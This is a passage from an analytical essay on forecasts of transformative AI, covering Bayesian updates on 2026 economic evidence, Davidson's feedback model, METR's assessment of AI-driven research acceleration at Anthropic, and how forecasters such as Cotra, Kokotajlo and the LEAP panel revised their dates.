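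Karnofsky responds that research differs from other work because it changes what everyone else can do. An AI that automated research could design better robots and find ways to train AI with less data, so AI would soon be able to do the remaining 7% to 50% of work. The simple model leaves out this effect. But new designs need experiments, factories and materials, which take time however fast AI can think. We could therefore know that AI can do research without knowing how much faster research would go.

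Both positions predict ordinary growth in 2026. They differ about what follows once AI can do most research, which has not happened yet.

### How far should ordinary growth move a forecast?

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The ratio of those two likelihoods determines how far a person should shift their belief towards the first.

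Suppose someone thinks AI is as likely to transform the economy by 2036 ("near") as to do so later or never ("distant"), and then learns that AI has had no visible effect on growth in 2026. They might give that observation a 99% probability if transformation is distant and 90% if it is near, since they would expect no visible effect yet even if transformation were ten or five years away. Multiplying even odds by the likelihood ratio of 90/99, or about 0.91, lowers the chance of a near transformation from 50% to 48%. Someone who began at 10% would go down to about 9%.

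Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is stronger evidence against a very early date for transformation than against a later one. If transformation were coming in 2027, the economy might well be speeding up by now. Suppose someone gave transformation in 2027 a 20% chance, and thought ordinary growth in 2026 was half as likely if it was coming as if it wasn't. They should lower their estimate to about 11%.

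Benchmark results also count against some skeptical views more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption is compatible with any score on a mathematics test, so a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is hardly evidence against it. Such a solution does count against people who doubted that AI could ever have original ideas.

### What evidence would move the odds?

Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, makes a similar point about policy in *The AI Moment?* (2026). She argues that transformations take time, so policymakers need to look for early indicators. The best indicators for a forecaster are ones that the two hypotheses predict differently. The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

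| By the end of 2028 | Chance if near | Chance if distant | 50% becomes, if it happens | 50% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes most Remote Labor Index projects, by human judgement | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| AI-run shops and cafés make as much profit as those with human managers | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| AI companies earn over $1 trillion a year | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
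| American productivity grows over 4% a year for two years | 25% | 2% | 93% | 43% |

Of the four, a rise in productivity would be the most convincing, but we would learn little if it didn't rise, because a boom could easily come after 2028 even if transformation is near. The freelance projects are more useful for detecting a stall. Agents' score on them rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year, so anyone who expects transformation by 2036 should be surprised if it is still below 50% at the end of 2028. The shops test the messy work that the two sides disagree about most, and either result would be informative.

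A forecaster can't multiply these ratios together, because one advance, such as models that learn at work, could produce several of the results at once. Some useful evidence also requires new experiments. METR has considered trials in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none of them, which would prevent people from keeping the tasks that AI does best out of the trial. Running such a trial with whole teams for months, and measuring the value of what they produced, would test whether doing tasks faster leads to more output. In testimony to the United States Senate, Rinehart (2026) called the gap between faster tasks and greater output the central problem in analysing AI's economic effects.

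## Is AI now speeding up AI research, which the 2021 model left out?

It is easier to tell whether faster tasks lead to greater output in an AI company than in the whole economy, because the company can test its product, better AI, every few months. The link also matters more for the forecast. In Cotra's compute model, algorithms improve and chips get cheaper at rates that depend only on the date, so an AI that could do half of an engineer's job in 2030 would not change either rate. Karnofsky's argument for explosive change was about AI doing research, but in the model behind his dates, AI contributes nothing to research until it becomes transformative.

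The 2021 model's forecast is too late if AI speeds up AI research before transformative AI arrives. By late 2026, AI was probably helping a great deal with this research, at least at Anthropic. The best outside estimate is that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though most of the evidence for this is secret.

### Davidson's feedback loop

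In 2023 Davidson, who had earlier calculated the prior from the history of AI research, published a model in which AI speeds up AI research. Like Cotra, he assumed that AI's capabilities depend on effective compute, but he replaced her single compute threshold with a separate one for each of many cognitive tasks, including those in research on chips and algorithms.

The simulation then repeats the same steps each year. The effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks and people move to the rest, so more research gets done. That research produces better chips and algorithms, which raise the next year's effective compute. Investors also spend more once AI has shown that it can do valuable work.

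Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the model on 10,000 combinations of inputs, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The feedback moved the median date from about 2053 to 2043. Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

The model's main weakness is that it still needs an estimate of the compute required for full automation, and Davidson based his on the biological anchors. If that estimate is too high, the model has AI start helping with research too late, which delays every later step. This is why Crox's lower requirement changed the date so much. The model also places every task on a single scale of effective compute, although AI learned to prove theorems long before it could run a café.

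Davidson's model also predicts progress that is too fast because it leaves out training time. A better algorithm helps only after a company has used it to train a new AI model, which takes months. When the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, added this delay to its own forecasting model in August 2026, very fast acceleration became less likely. Running Davidson's simulation 10,000 times also shows only what follows from the ranges he chose, and in 2023 he had almost no data on how much AI helped researchers.

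### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has since published a good deal of such data.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Company records |
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Company records |
| Share of code contributions that Claude wrote, September 2026 | Over 90% | Company records |
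| Share of research and development that Claude led, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Speed-up in coding, April 2026 | 4 times | Staff survey |
| Speed-up from internal models, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Informal staff reports |

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The figures for later code come from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, as reported by Infobae, and the 26% comes from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude worked under human supervision in that 26%.

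Lines of code are a poor measure of research speed. By that measure, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster between spring and summer, which Anthropic does not claim. The extra code is still some evidence of a speedup. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that eight times as much code implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. To illustrate, suppose research output is a product of code and everything else, with code given an exponent of one third. Eight times the code then multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa assumed that each line was worth as much as a line written before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagreed. If AI writes long-winded code, or code for experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, the gain is smaller.

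The staff surveys also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's first trial had already shown that programmers are bad at judging how AI affects their speed.

### METR's estimate

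METR then studied the question more closely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

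METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

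Other reasonable analyses of the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. As possible explanations, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration would be an artefact.

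The finding is more impressive because METR compared the past year with a period that already included much of the effect of reasoning models. Developers introduced those models in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributed to them.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was much less certain about this than about the acceleration itself. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Before METR's assessment, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

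Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. The published index is therefore some evidence that progress has sped up, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about the cause, and they can't tell how much that judgement depends on what employees said.

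A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the full version, because the details could help other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors like fast progress. But its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which gives it a reason to report a figure below two. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the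 private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this case, at least, Anthropic's public statement made the acceleration look smaller than its private evidence did.

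### Why faster researchers speed up progress by less

If AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive, progress speeds up by less than that, for two reasons. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI can't supply more of it by working faster. Only part of progress comes from better software, and the rest comes from larger training runs.

A formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, covers the testing:

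Software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the factor by which research labour has increased, and C is the same factor for experiment compute. If C stays at 1 and L is 1.7, software progress is 1.7^0.55, or about 1.34, times as fast. If software and larger training runs normally contribute equally to AI progress, the overall pace is about 1.17 times as fast, the average of 1.34 for software and 1 for training runs.

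| Researchers' productivity | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.9 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 7.4 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

METR's estimate therefore implies that AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the same argument with slightly different weights and gets a four- to ninefold gain. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A tenfold gain would mean that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff, since people in large teams get in each other's way. Cotra calls her figure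 very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that employees report.

The speed-up would also move the compute model's date from 2031 to 2029. Effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year, and by the higher measure of algorithmic progress, the largest run of 2026 falls short of the medium-horizon anchor by a factor of 41,000. Closing that gap would take 4.3 years at the old pace and 2.5 years at 1.7 times that pace. Feedback moves the date less here than in Davidson's model because progress is already so fast, but the calculation assumes that the speed-up never grows.

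### From a speed-up to dates

The AI Futures Project expects AI's speed-up of AI research to grow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. The index gives almost the same result, 1.72, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. They then asked when this would lead to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

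| What the method extends or assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index adds more and more speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software can drive an explosion alone | During 2027 |
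| Full simulation, keeping only runs that match 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The last method uses the group's existing simulation, keeps only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matches METR's estimate, and finds when those runs produce a superhuman researcher. The date is later if the runs must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

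The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's ratings of its own work, or reports from Anthropic's employees. If one of those is inflated, several dates are too early. All the forecasters still concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large (1.7-fold or more) in November, even with the inputs of Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo thought AI had made coding twice as fast and that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, coding would be about 2.5 times as fast by November. Even if all research had sped up as much as coding,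 the formula above would give an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold.

Kokotajlo had deliberately discounted the reports of Anthropic's staff, who said in April that they were coding four times as fast with AI. He gave weight to METR's trials, which had found much smaller gains, and to Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up for research labour as a whole. If he had accepted the staff's figure and kept the five-month doubling, his estimate of the coding speed-up would have reached about 9 by November. The formula would have turned that into an overall speed-up of about 2.2, close to METR's estimate. This suggests that he discounted the staff's reports too heavily, unless METR also relied on similar reports.

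The August model gave a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold only a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the new estimate. For someone who trusted that model, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one to make the odds even. Evidence from an index whose estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 is not that strong by itself. The forecasters' large revision therefore makes sense only if they already thought their model might be badly wrong. They say they do not yet know where it went wrong, so the February 2027 date, which comes from the few runs that fit, is the least reliable in the table.

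### How much of it is compute?

Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more valuable, and Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%.

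The formula shows how this could happen. If labour and experimental compute both triple, software progress also triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI. The researchers would be only three times as productive, whereas the same progress without extra compute would require them to be more than seven times as productive.

AI can fairly be called the cause of the past year's acceleration, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the compute without AI. But the role of compute matters for the next year. A company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has trained one, while extra compute has to come from a supply of chips that grows about 2.5-fold a year. The more the acceleration depends on compute, the less it can lead to further acceleration.

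### Will the acceleration continue?

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz concludes from this and the measured speed-up that AI could be less than a year from improving itself without human help. Davidson (2026) is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report*, he became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence.

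His reason is that experiments could become the bottleneck later. Suppose 45% of software research time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI can't shorten the wait. Software progress could then be at most 1/0.45, or 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress 1.6 times. METR's central estimate is already evidence against a limit that low. But a milder version, in which the software speed-up is 1/(0.55/√L + 0.45)² when researchers are L times as productive, fits the evidence well if they are eight times as productive today. Under this version, overall progress would be at most three times as fast, however productive researchers become. Nobody can measure productivity well enough to tell eight times from the five that Greenblatt's formula requires, so the past year's evidence can't show whether such a ceiling exists.

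Davidson divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Without extra compute, progress accelerates only if a doubling of software efficiency leads, through all three links, to more than one further doubling. Suppose a doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, a doubling of labour counts for 0.55 of a doubling of effort, and a doubling of effort yields the 1.25 doublings of efficiency that Crox assumed. The product is 0.69, so each round adds less than the one before. But better models are also better researchers, so a doubling of efficiency could add more than one doubling of labour, and about one and a half would be enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson thinks METR's findings most strengthen this link between better AI and research labour.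 He also warns that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case software could not advance far without larger training runs.

The other doubt is whether models have the judgement that research requires. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success. Choosing which experiments to run with scarce compute is a different skill, and it matters more as experiments become the bottleneck. In most of the simulation runs that fit METR's estimate, AI's research taste had already reached about the level of a median researcher by September 2026. Yet METR's staff did not find the tests that models designed that autumn useful. Designing tests is ordinary work for an AI researcher, and for the 2027 dates to hold, models must become better at such work than the best people within about a year.

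## Where do forecasts of transformative AI stand now?

In 2021, none of the forecasts Karnofsky relied on gave transformative AI much chance of arriving by 2027. Most of the people who shaped his forecast have since moved to earlier dates, some several times. Other well-informed people still don't expect it until the 2040s or 2050s.

### How Cotra's date moved

In 2020 Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%, with a median of about 2050, close to her model's result. Two years later she put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her estimate for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which means she thought her new evidence was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

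Her most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made that work ten times faster would shorten the time to one year.

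The lower bar also weakened her argument that training would be slow and take a lot of compute. She had expected a transformative model to need practice at learning unfamiliar skills efficiently, and she had seen little evidence that the compute needed for such practice was falling. But an AI that speeds up AI research may not need that ability, so she put more weight on models trained with quick feedback. She also explicitly gave some weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

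Her other reasons counted for less:

- Investors and researchers would respond to AI's successes, so spending and algorithms would not simply follow fixed trends.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and on some benchmarks it had beaten forecasters' expectations.
- A dollar bought almost ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

Two developments pointed the other way. The Chinchilla study implied that a model of a given size needs more data than she had thought, and companies had been slow to turn language models into useful products.

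Readers found it odd that Cotra's new numbers implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training could not keep growing so fast for long, and that the yearly chance should fall once that growth slowed. One reader agreed, but said her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would come around 2040, and that if she allowed for uncertainty about the date, the yearly chance would fall more gradually.

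In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. By spring, her median for "AI research parity" was early 2030, according to Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). A field reaches parity when it would lose more by giving up its AI than by losing all its people. Her median for parity across the whole chain that produces AI, including chip factories and power plants, was mid-2032.

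In August Cotra scored ten of her January predictions on Planned Obsolescence (2026) and found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her predictions, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the larger milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. After METR assessed Anthropic in November, Cotra wrote that the evidence, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

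Karnofsky does not appear to have published updates to his three probabilities, so Cotra's numbers are the best guide to how the thinking behind the 2021 forecast has changed.

### The AI Futures Project changes direction twice

Daniel Kokotajlo once had a median date of 2027 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By the time he and his colleagues wrote the AI 2027 scenario, his median was somewhat later. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, and two of the three ranges extended past 2050.

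At the end of 2025 the group built a new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was then late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

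Three months later they moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Based on new data, they now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone makes his date about six months earlier.

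In August Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts only slightly. Then METR published its assessment, and in November Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

These swings are large for forecasts about the next few years, but they stayed within the uncertainty the forecasters had already stated. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces that forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and notes that few people who hear "four years" would imagine a range that wide.

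### Other forecasts

Several other forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, whose median forecast for AI that learns on the job was 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

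On Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was still 2045 when Ord wrote, though he had also moved his forecast earlier since 2023. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred.

The largest recent survey of informed opinion, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives much later dates. In April and May, the LEAP panel forecast when more than half its members would agree that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much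 as the professional.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Reports of the 2050 date can easily leave out its condition. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

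| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Nothing from outside halts research |
| Karnofsky | September 2021 | Transformative AI | About 2060 | None stated |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | About 2040 | None stated |
| Erdil | By early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | None stated |
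| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | None stated |
| Metaculus | By early 2026 | AGI | About five years away | None stated |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | AI research parity | Early 2030 | None stated |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | AI production parity | Mid-2032 | None stated |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI research parity | Early 2031 | Mostly ignores aggressive policy to slow AI |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI production and warfare | Late 2034 | Mostly ignores aggressive policy to slow AI |
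| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | None stated |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | None stated |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel agrees | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel agrees | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Sentinel | By November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | None stated |
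| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait. She distinguishes three stages of automation. AI is "adequate" in a field once it can make any progress at all without people, then reaches parity, and then "supremacy", when removing the people would increase output. In AI research, she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

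Cotra's median differs by about two and a half years depending on whether the milestone is automating AI research or automating the physical industries behind AI, and Greenblatt's differs by almost four. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates a similar gap in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives even odds that less than four years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields, and a 25% chance that more than ten will.

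Subtracting one median from another exaggerates the expected wait between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about three and a half years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. A long delay at either step can hold up the later milestone, which pushes its median back. He also thinks the second milestone will probably follow faster if the first comes early.

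Definitions therefore explain a few years of the spread, but not the gap between Kokotajlo and the LEAP experts. Kokotajlo's 2030 median was for AI that matches the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. The LEAP panel's AGI only has to outperform a very good professional, so it should come first, yet the panel's date is 20 years later than Kokotajlo's, or 27 years without the condition. The panel also requires that most members agree, which could account for some delay, but hardly for decades.

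### What the conditions hide

A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown has to be adjusted for the chance of one before it can be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. Their overall probability is 45%, so they should think it more likely than not that none will arrive that year.

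Forecasters may be too quick to dismiss the possibility that regulation will delay AI. One reader of Cotra's 2022 figures pointed out that governments have tightly regulated nuclear power and human cloning, while leaving cars and computers fairly free. A model in which AI progress depends on huge amounts of computation also implies that governments could slow it, because chip factories are expensive and easy to find. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no such delay would look badly wrong.

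METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. Most of the model's runs still reach 99% automation of AI research by the early to middle 2030s.

### What people really disagree about

Some of the remaining gap comes from timing. The LEAP panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its members may have changed their forecasts since. Their near-term forecasts were already too slow. The experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

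But faster progress in 2026 does not settle the main disagreement, which is about how quickly AI that can do AI research would learn to do everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated soon. They expect progress beyond AI research to be slow because AI will need data from fields where data is hard to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give these people little reason to change their minds.

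Tadepalli also doubts the speed-up itself. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its experimental compute before giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to have frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Greenblatt's formula from the last section, that implies researchers who are only about 1.3 times as fast:

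(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.3

This check is useful because people may think harder about what they would give up than about how many times faster they feel. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, which already helped programmers a good deal, so the answer measures only the gain from newer models. It also comes from a different company. The answer suggests that a sevenfold gain is too high for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the total gain is as small as 1.3-fold.

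### The same forecasts in the form Karnofsky used

Some of these forecasts are detailed enough to calculate a chance by 2036 and by 2060. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. The third term ends in January 2037, so these add up to a 76% chance by the end of 2036. The figures below for the LEAP experts and Ord assume that probability accumulates evenly between the dates they gave.

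| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | More than 10% | About 50% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 35% | More than 60% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | About 15% | About 53% |
| Ord, early 2026 | A little over 40% | More than 50% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 76% | About 90% |

The LEAP experts' median forecast in 2026 is close to Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, though some people quote it as a sceptical answer to him. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines used to mean no sign of AGI for at least 30 years, while many people now use the term for 10 to 20 years.

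The panel's forecasts of AI's effects are more aggressive than its forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Experts gave a 24% chance to level 9, which is as important as agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is as important as the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI by 2040, but their AGI dates imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by then. Either they think AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, or their answers are inconsistent.

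### Do forecasters copy one another?

The short timelines come from a small circle of people. Dario Amodei, who helped shape Karnofsky's original 10% figure in 2016, now runs Anthropic. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would be smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027. His company's internal data are the main evidence for the November forecasts.

In 2022, Cotra described social pressure to shorten her timelines. She constantly heard that they were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although almost everyone outside her circle would have called them too short. Most of her friends had staked their careers on AI risk, and short timelines made that choice look better. She also saw pressure in the other direction, since a large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable.

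Selection has a similar effect, even without copying. Someone who thinks transformative AI is 60 years away has little reason to spend years forecasting it, so the most detailed forecasts come from people who expect it soon. LEAP draws on a wider group, including economists and policy researchers. But Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, so a wider panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

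Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence when they share sources. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of r, their average is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. For ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts. In November, Davidson, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all moved their forecasts earlier after reading the same METR assessment, so their revisions should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

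The forecasters' revisions don't look biased in one direction, though. During 2025 Greenblatt moved his median for fully automated AI research back from about January 2032 to about January 2034, and the AI Futures Project also moved its forecast later. In spring 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier, citing the strength of the same few models. People who only wanted to confirm a short timeline would not have lengthened it in public, so these forecasters do respond to evidence. But they read the same evidence at the same time, so they are likely to share any errors. Tadepalli still finds the latest revisions suspiciously asymmetric. He sees Google DeepMind's return to the frontier as evidence that AI-assisted research does not yet decide which company leads.

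Ord recommends a broad forecast that gives weight to several camps, since well-informed people have disagreed for years. An equal mixture of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast and the LEAP experts' gives about a 45% chance by 2036, close to Ord's own figure, though the equal weights are arbitrary. Recent near-term results favour the faster camp, but they don't test the step from automated AI research to everything else, where the two camps disagree most.
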